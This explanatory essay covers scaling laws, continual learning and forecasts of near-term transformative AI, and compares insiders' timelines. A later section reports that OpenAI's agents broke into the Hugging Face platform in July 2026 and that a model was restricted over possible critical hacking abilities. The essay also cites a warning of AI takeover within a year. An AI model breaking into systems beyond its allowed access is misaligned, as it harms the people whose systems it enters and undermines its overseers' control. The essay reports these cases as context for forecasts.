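# Scaling, continual learning and the case for near-term transformative AI

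## What is the argument that transformative AI is near?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and science would rival that of the industrial revolution. Many people inside the leading AI companies think it will likely arrive within a few years. Their case is mainly technical. AI models have kept improving as companies put more computation and data into them, and insiders expect this to continue. Today's models still can't learn lastingly from experience on the job, as every competent employee can, but insiders expect either to solve that problem soon or to find that it does not matter much.

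Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI would count if it could do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that went on to cause such a transition. It would also count if it could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. A surveillance or weapons technology built on AI could also qualify if it drove a transition of that size by itself. Karnofsky was explicit that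 none of this requires a machine with the full range of human abilities, and one branch of the insiders' argument depends on that point.

### Making and using a language model

The systems in question are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between two neurons has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly the first affects the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives the example of a network that processes images. The network's first layers may pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network does something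 useful, without a programmer writing rules for recognizing edges or faces.

Training begins with pre-training. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the network (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the network predicts each next token by assigning a probability to every candidate. The loss measures the error in these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of one tenth gives about 2.3, and a probability of one gives zero. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times.

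The resulting model is good at continuing text, but that doesn't necessarily make it good at work. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Many tasks in mathematics and programming are verifiable, meaning that a computer can assign the reward, for example by checking a proof or running a program's tests. For qualities a computer can't check this way, such as tone or helpfulness, developers can use people's ratings.

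Both stages use compute, meaning arithmetic operations, and so does running the finished model. A "reasoning" model uses more than most, because it writes out intermediate steps before its final answer.

When a company releases a model, it normally freezes the weights, so a user who tells a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this is easy to forget. Companies freeze the weights partly because further training tends to damage what the network could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Malicious users could also quickly corrupt a model that updated itself on their feedback. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats a third reason, which is bureaucratic, as the most serious. A model's test results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once its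 weights change.

The user can still change the input. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, could hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Models can adapt to what is in the window without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an early case in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Amodei would give a model a list of house prices and floor areas, and it would continue the pattern by doing a crude linear regression on numbers it had not been trained on.

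In-context learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context window. Chatbots that seem to remember a user from last month retrieve notes from a separate database. A model capable of continual learning would gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities.

Patel (2025) illustrates the difference with more than a hundred hours spent trying to get language models to help produce a podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays passage by passage. The models did these jobs at about five out of ten and did not improve from one session to the next. Within a session, Patel could reject and rewrite several paragraphs, and the models' suggestions for the next one would become good, but they lost this understanding of Patel's taste when the session ended. The human editors had become extremely good, mostly by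 noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. Patel compares working with the models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, which would not teach anyone to play however good the instructions became.

The models have improved a great deal since that essay, but the complaint remains. In November 2026, Patel noted in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but still "can't be my video editor".

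### Where the scaling idea came from

The belief that more compute and data produce better models is older than ChatGPT. Amodei set it down in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which is known mainly through Amodei's own later descriptions. Amodei dates it to 2017 but also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it mid-2018. Its claim was that clever techniques matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. Amodei recalls listing seven:

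1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and its distribution, which has to be broad;
4. how long training lasts;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, the methods that keep the numbers inside the network stable so that a large training run does not break down.

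Amodei meant the document's hypothesis to cover language models as well as systems that played Go and video games, which researchers were also scaling up at the time.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, came to much the same view from the history of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps for a while. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and sooner or later a more general method that can use much more of it outperforms theirs.

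Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers also replaced hand-designed features with deep learning. Sutton concluded that two methods, search and learning, seem to scale without limit, and that researchers should build these into their systems instead of their own discoveries.

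Amodei regards the two hypotheses as basically the same. They overlap, but *The Bitter Lesson* supports less of the case for near-term transformative AI than this suggests. It generalises about which methods win in the long run, and includes no dates and no claim about language models. A reader can therefore accept all of it and still think that the industry is scaling the wrong thing. Sutton himself, according to Patel, is unpersuaded by language models. In Patel's tentative paraphrase, the objection is that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom practice environments to learn how to use Excel.

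What turned the general idea into something companies could plan around was the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute. A simple version is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the compute spent on training, E is the loss that would remain however much compute went in, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 11% of the loss above E. The attraction is that a company can estimate the benefit of a very expensive run before paying for it. The drawback is in the same formula, since every further step of that kind costs ten times as much as the one before.

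### The argument in six premises

Nobody has issued an official version of the insiders' case. Put together from what they and their critics have said, it runs as follows.

1. More compute and data reliably improve models.
2. Reinforcement learning extends this improvement from predicting text to carrying out tasks.
3. The inputs (chips, electricity, data, money) will keep growing for long enough.
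4. The gains carry over to real work.
5. Either (a) researchers will solve continual learning soon, or (b) transformative AI does not need it.
6. AI will speed up AI research itself.

Therefore transformative AI is likely within a few years.

A lower loss, the subject of Premise 1, is worth little to an employer, so Premise 2 connects it to useful work. Amodei argues by analogy with pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing; models generalised broadly only when developers trained them on text from across the internet. Amodei expects RL to follow the same course, from mathematics contests to programming to a wide range of tasks. On this view, developers have models practise in spreadsheets and office messaging programs to give them enough variety to cope with tasks they have never practised, rather than to teach those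 particular skills.

Without premise 3, the first two premises imply only that models would improve if someone kept paying to scale them up. Premise 3 also gives the argument its urgency. Patel argued in 2025 that training compute could not keep growing at its current pace past the end of the decade, and that progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. If so, the yearly chance of a breakthrough is highest now and will fall later.

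Premise 4 covers two gaps. The first is between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that it cannot. Amodei is very confident about the checkable tasks but has a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The second gap is between a capable model and a changed economy. Companies have to set permissions, satisfy their lawyers and retrain their staff, and Amodei expects them to adopt AI faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. Because of this second gap, forecasters who appear to disagree about dates may only be dating different things. Karnofsky's rough definition is based on the transition itself, while much of his detailed definition depends on what the systems can do.

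Amodei defends both branches of premise 5. For (b), he argues that training already gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that the context window can supply much of the rest, since a million tokens is days or weeks of human reading. He thinks this may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and is certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. In February 2026 he guessed that the "country of geniuses" was one to three years away. Some people outside the companies agree about (b). Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who expects continued scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that models could be transformational even if they never learned continually. For (a), Amodei sees a good chance that continual learning will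 be solved within a year or two, and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026.

On premise 6, Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models now excel. Much of it consists of well-defined problems with measurable answers, such as whether a change to the training recipe lowers the loss on text held back from training. A model could therefore be very good at AI research but mediocre at most other jobs. Its discoveries would still apply broadly, because learning algorithms do. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work for images as well. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

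The argument needs premises 1 to 4, at least in some form, and either branch of premise 5. Premise 6 is optional, but it offers another way to reach 5(a), because AI systems doing research could find the learning method that human researchers had not. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay that once AI matches the best programmers, research will accelerate, and a learning method that might otherwise have come in 2032 will come within months. This route also requires only a weaker form of premise 4, since at first the gains need to carry over only to AI research. It explains how Patel could move from expecting human-like learning on the job in about 2032 to expecting superintelligence by 2030, while still having no AI video editor.

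Some made-up numbers show how the argument's structure affects its odds. If premises 1 to 4 each have an independent 90% chance of being true, all four hold about 66% of the time. If 5(a) and 5(b) each have an independent 50% chance, at least one holds 75% of the time, and the whole argument succeeds about 49% of the time. Another 50% chance of success through premise 6 raises that to about 57%. But the premises are not really independent. The AI that is supposed to make up for a failure of premise 5 itself depends on premises 1 to 3, so if scaling stalls early, that route probably fails too.

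## How soon do insiders expect it, and how sure are they?

Most people in or near the leading AI companies who have recently given dates expect AI to outperform human experts at all computer work between 2027 and the early 2030s. They are less sure of the year than the best-known quotations suggest. Some of those quotations are guesses, others are company targets, and the speakers are often talking about different systems.

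### Amodei's odds

In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He assigned half of the other 10% to events that could set back the whole industry, such as turmoil inside several companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The rest reflects his remaining doubt about tasks that a computer can't check.

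About half an hour later, Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor with six months in the job. Amodei replied that the "country of geniuses" would be able to do it. He put the chance of all this happening within ten years at "99%, 95%" and added a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. The 99% is inconsistent with his earlier answer, which allowed 5% for wars and other disruptions alone. His earlier 90% is the better figure to quote because he gave reasons for it.

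Amodei's 90% and his hunch of "one to three years" are consistent. If the "country of geniuses" has the same chance p of arriving every year, the chance that it has still not arrived after n years is (1 − p)^n. With p at about 20.6%, that is 50% after three years and 10% after ten, so a person who saw a steady chance of roughly one in five each year would give both of Amodei's answers. When people quote "one to three years" alone, it sounds much firmer than these odds, which leave a 25% chance of waiting more than six years, until after early 2032.

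Anthropic's spending suggests the same. The company is spending heavily in the belief that powerful AI is coming, but it isn't staking its survival on the exact year. Patel argued that a company that really expected a country of geniuses within three years should buy all the compute it could get. Amodei answered that Anthropic has to commit to data centres a year or two ahead, and would go bankrupt if it bought for the fastest case and the revenue came a year late. He worried mainly about how quickly customers would start paying, but he also gave the example of the geniuses arriving in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

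### Company dates

Patel also read out a prediction from Anthropic that by late 2026 or early 2027, AI systems will match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, use the same software interfaces as people doing digital work, and be able to interact with the physical world. Amodei said the description came from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and that his date of 2026, or maybe 2027, was also a hunch. He would not be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. The prediction therefore adds little to the 50/50 guess above, and citing both as evidence probably counts the same opinion twice.

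OpenAI's best-known date is a target. In autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a plan for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher that can run its own research projects by March 2028, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached the intern stage by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The researcher planned for 2028 could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

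It is a little unclear how independent this researcher is supposed to be. Pachocki's plan described it as fully autonomous, while OpenAI's 2026 statement describes one that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards March 2028 but attaches no probability to the date. The target shows what management thinks is worth attempting, and reaching the intern stage on schedule makes it more credible, although OpenAI both set that test and judged the result. But a company can sensibly aim for something it has only a 30% chance of achieving, so March 2028 isn't necessarily OpenAI's median forecast.

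OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has become less specific. In September 2025, he said he would be very surprised if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This is a low standard, and models that solve Millennium Prize problems may already meet it. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. But he gave no date and said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029 (Sanders, 2026).

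### One forecaster, several dates

The effect of definitions is clearest when one person gives dates for several milestones. Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers in September for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open-source models, and Charlie O'Neill leads model training at Baseten. Patel remarked that they could speak on the record because their companies are relatively open; many people at the more secretive companies can't.

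In *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the conversation, 张 lists their answers to three quick questions. The "remote worker" is an AI that could smoothly carry out a complex month-long project and work with colleagues on it.

| | Remote worker | AI researchers become ten times as productive | AI beats top experts at all cognitive work on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | About 1 year, but uneven | 2 years | 3 to 4 years |
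| Millidge | 3 years | 2 years | About 5 years |
| O'Neill | 1 year with good software interfaces, 2 through a web browser | 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years |

Schulman's timeline depends on the milestone. He expects AI to do office work in a year, but expects AI that beats the experts to take up to four years. O'Neill's timelines are further apart. He thinks an AI remote worker is close, but that his own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment will hold back research for much longer.

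Schulman and O'Neill also disagree about the order of events. Schulman, like Patel, thinks AI research is relatively easy for AI. O'Neill thinks automating it is practically the same as superintelligence, because so many tasks require continual learning and synthesizing very long contexts, and current systems are weak at both. In O'Neill's view, automated research can't be a shortcut to continual learning, because AI would have to overcome those weaknesses first.

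None of the three treated fast progress as certain. Patel asked them for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might master everything people can turn into a benchmark or training environment but fail to apply those skills in real situations, though he thought this unlikely. Schulman said that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle might repeat more times than anyone expects. O'Neill worried that today's recipe might produce models that learn far less well than is possible, and that those models might be unable to discover the missing idea.

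### The close observers

The most aggressive detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The group is careful about definitions, which it frames as choices that a company would make:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
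- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Eli Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Their 80% ranges were very wide. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and even the narrowest, Kokotajlo's, ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

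Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that an SAR, which is harder to build than an Automated Coder, would probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The group changed its forecast mainly because the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had assigned less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as the group inferred from METR's report.

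The forecasters checked the new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. The runs of their older model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same few months of data from Anthropic, some of it staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them. The forecasters also published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. They were right to respond to surprising evidence, but this large change in their forecast rests mainly on one report, and the next report could reverse it.

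In November, Kokotajlo discussed the same questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gave odds above 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, the only one of the two who currently works at a leading AI company, gave odds of around 20% (he said 10–20% in the conversation). His median date for full automation is 2040.

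Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, a company's stock of chips and its supply of data, apart from what AI generates, stay fixed, but better AI systems find ways to use them more efficiently, which produces still better systems, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that this loop would greatly speed up progress once AI has fully automated AI research, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil accepts that the loop could run for many orders of magnitude and fit something like ten years of progress into six months, but he doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that it will.

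Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, has given the most alarming time frame. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects very rapid progress very soon and sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. This is a warning about a risk that would matter even if its probability were well below 50%, so it isn't directly comparable to Schulman's three to four years, which is a best guess.

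### Comparing like with like

The table converts intervals such as "three years" into calendar dates.

| Who and when | What they predict | By when | How sure | Slowdown or other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Feb 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Early 2036 | 90%; later "99%, 95%" | Allows for war and company turmoil |
| Amodei, Feb 2026 | The same | Early 2027 to early 2029 | Hunch, about 50% | None stated |
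| Anthropic, quoted Feb 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Company date; a hunch, according to Amodei | None stated |
| OpenAI, Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | Company goal | May slow or stop for safety |
| Altman, Dec 2026 | "Singularity" | No date | No probability | Wants limits on self-improvement |
| Schulman, Sept 2026 | AI beats top experts at all cognitive work on a computer | Late 2029 to late 2030 | Best guess | None stated |
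| AI Futures Project, Nov 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, Nov 2026 | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, Nov 2026 | AI takeover | Within 6 to 12 months | A risk | Calls for a pause |
| Kokotajlo, Nov 2026 | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% | None stated |
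| Erdil, Nov 2026 | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% | None stated |
| Erdil, Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Median | None stated |

The dates run from late 2026 to 2040. Much of that spread arises because they refer to different milestones, listed in the column next to them. For AI that can take over AI research, the AI Futures Project expects 2027 and OpenAI is aiming for March 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. These dates are within about two years of each other, although O'Neill would presumably put the milestone in the 2030s. OpenAI's target is also less ambitious than it appears beside the others, because it is a supervised AI researcher, which could be very useful without being better than the best human teams.

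The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat experts at everything done on a computer by the end of 2027, and Amodei gives roughly even odds by early 2029 at the latest. Schulman's best guess is 2029 or 2030, and Millidge's is about 2031. These estimates span around four years, or up to nine if the far end of O'Neill's range is included. Erdil's 2040 estimate is for "full automation", which normally includes physical work, so it probably doesn't belong in this comparison.

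The forecasts can also be compared at a single date. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert by the start of 2029 at more than 50%, and Amodei puts the chance of something similar at about 50%. Erdil's 20% counts only an explosion, so his total should be slightly higher. The gap reflects a real disagreement about how much software progress speeds up further software progress, so better definitions can't remove it. Still, Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil did not think the difference between their odds was huge, and that both consider the situation urgent enough to need a serious plan.

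None of these milestones is quite the same as transformative AI. Amodei called the arrival of the geniuses a "starting gun". He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in one or two years, or possibly five, though he found it hard to imagine the industry not reaching that level before 2030. In his slow but plausible case, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. On his estimates, the transformation itself would come at least a year or two after most of the dates above.

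### If companies or governments slow down

The AI Futures Project's dates are explicitly conditional. In August the project assumed that development would go as fast as was technically feasible, and in November it assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Dropping such an assumption can lower a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of an SAR in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent one. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, so an SAR in 2027 goes from likely to slightly unlikely.

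Most of the others did not say what they assumed. Patel told Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill to leave out wars, bans and political shocks when they explained what might delay superintelligence past 2036, but their quick forecasts had no explicit conditions. Millidge still brought up regulation, saying in 张's transcript that if the world looks normal in the mid-2030s, drastic regulation is a likelier reason than any technical obstacle.

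Several forecasters are also trying to slow AI progress, which would make their own early dates wrong. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both want a pause, and Altman told interviewers that there will have to be limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. OpenAI has already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

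However, restricting one model may not delay the field by much. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI says the computing power allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

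## What does more pre-training compute and data buy?

More pre-training compute and data lower a model's loss, but the amount needed for each further reduction rises steeply and fairly predictably. It is much harder to predict what a lower loss will let a model do, and in 2025 outsiders could not tell whether the leading companies were still gaining much from pre-training.

### The formula

As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, the loss falls along a power law as models, datasets and compute grow. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, so the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

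L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers by training many models and finding the values that best fit their losses.

The formula splits the loss into three parts. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how "My favourite city is" continues. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a limited number of tokens. A company that enlarges only the model soon sees little improvement, since even an infinitely large network would have a loss of E + B/D^b.

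*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute by counting operations. To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per weight per token. Training a network with N weights on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations.

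With a fixed budget, a company that doubles the model must therefore halve the data. Suppose it makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens, which leaves the compute almost unchanged. The size penalty falls by about a per cent of itself, and the data penalty rises by about b per cent. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best amount of data in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are about equal, both powers are about one half, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. When both are at their best values, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to 1/C^(ab/(a+b)), which is the simpler formula that uses compute alone.

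### How to spend the compute

Kaplan's team, which included Amodei (then at OpenAI), trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of weights, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting it. Doubling the weights cut the loss by about 5%. These first formulas set no lower limit on the loss, although the team noted that the curve "must flatten out eventually".

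"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most new compute into bigger models, so that a company with ten times the compute would make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers roughly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so the loss partway through a run, before the rate had come down, was higher than it would have been in a shorter run planned to end at that point.

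To test their advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the weights (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This confirmed a prediction the team had made from much smaller models, and it made 20 tokens per weight a standard rule of thumb.

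The formula's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. The published constants fitted these points badly and implied about 70 tokens per weight, contradicting Chinchilla's own design. Error margins as narrow as those reported would have required some 600,000 training runs. One cause was rounding, and the other was a fitting program that stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per weight, in line with the team's two other methods, but raise the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82.

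Researchers are still adjusting the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with a link between model size and data like Kaplan's. On one large set of training runs, its formula roughly halved the errors within the fitted range but barely improved the most distant extrapolations, which matter to a company planning a run larger than any before.

Forecasts made in advance are better evidence than a close fit to old runs. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reports that the Marin team publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 before starting a run of about 10^23 operations. The finished model's loss was slightly lower.

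### What a hundredfold increase buys

Chinchilla's dimensions make a convenient example. With Hoffmann's published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28), the loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Using ten times as many weights divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. Using ten times as many tokens divides the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The new loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81, and the run uses 10 × 10 = 100 times as much compute. The table includes another tenfold increase in both, along with the corrected constants.

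| Weights | Tokens | Training operations | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

With the published constants, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above the floor, and the formula sets no limit on how often this can happen. But the first increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06. If the smallest run cost $1 million, the next would cost $100 million and the third $10 billion, at constant prices. Optimists can therefore cite this table to show that scaling works, and sceptics can cite it to show that returns diminish. They disagree about whether the next 0.06 is worth the price.

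Companies no longer aim for the lowest loss per training dollar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A company also has to pay to run its model, perhaps for millions of users, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per weight. On the corrected constants, a model of that size trained on that much data would use about 20% more training compute than Chinchilla and have a slightly worse loss, about 2.02 compared with 1.97. But it would need only about a ninth as many operations to produce each token.

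### Loss and ability

The drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 raises the probability the model gives to the correct next token from about 14% to 16%, taking the geometric average. That is a small gain, but Hoffmann's formula puts Gopher and Chinchilla only about 0.06 apart in loss, and their MMLU scores differed by more than seven points.

Most tokens are easy or unimportant, so a small change in average loss can hide a large change on the few that matter. Tasks also often need many correct steps in a row, so smooth progress on the steps can look like a sudden new ability. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task about 11% of the time, compared with 35% at 90% per step and 60% at 95%.

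A model can also improve without its test scores rising. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* says that Delphi models trained with less than about 10^21 operations score near chance on the harder measures, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. On a multiple-choice question, the correct answer can become steadily more likely without becoming the model's first choice.

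Some abilities also improve faster than others. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 operations. As compute grew, the gaps between academic subjects on MMLU narrowed, while the gaps between regional dialects of English changed depending on each dialect's population. Chinchilla did better than Gopher overall but worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

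Researchers are trying to predict test scores directly. *Universal scaling law* (2026) proposes formulas for how both loss and test scores change throughout training, at any scale. These would help a company forecast how a model will do on an existing test, but not the loss at which a model will first do something nobody has a test for. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about OpenAI's recent loss figures: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

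### Did pre-training stop paying?

By 2025, many people thought that scaling up pre-training had stopped producing large gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4 but disappointed those who had hoped for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while reinforcement learning was producing obvious gains. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) listed as an open question whether the returns from pre-training were "really mostly dead". But Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the pre-training scaling laws had "continued going" and were still producing gains at Anthropic, though he gave no figures.

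On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 of its models before any reinforcement learning. All were tested on the same text, taken from OpenAI's own codebase and kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that gives these figures, argues that loss is the best way to follow the underlying progress of AI and that companies should base shared safety standards on it.

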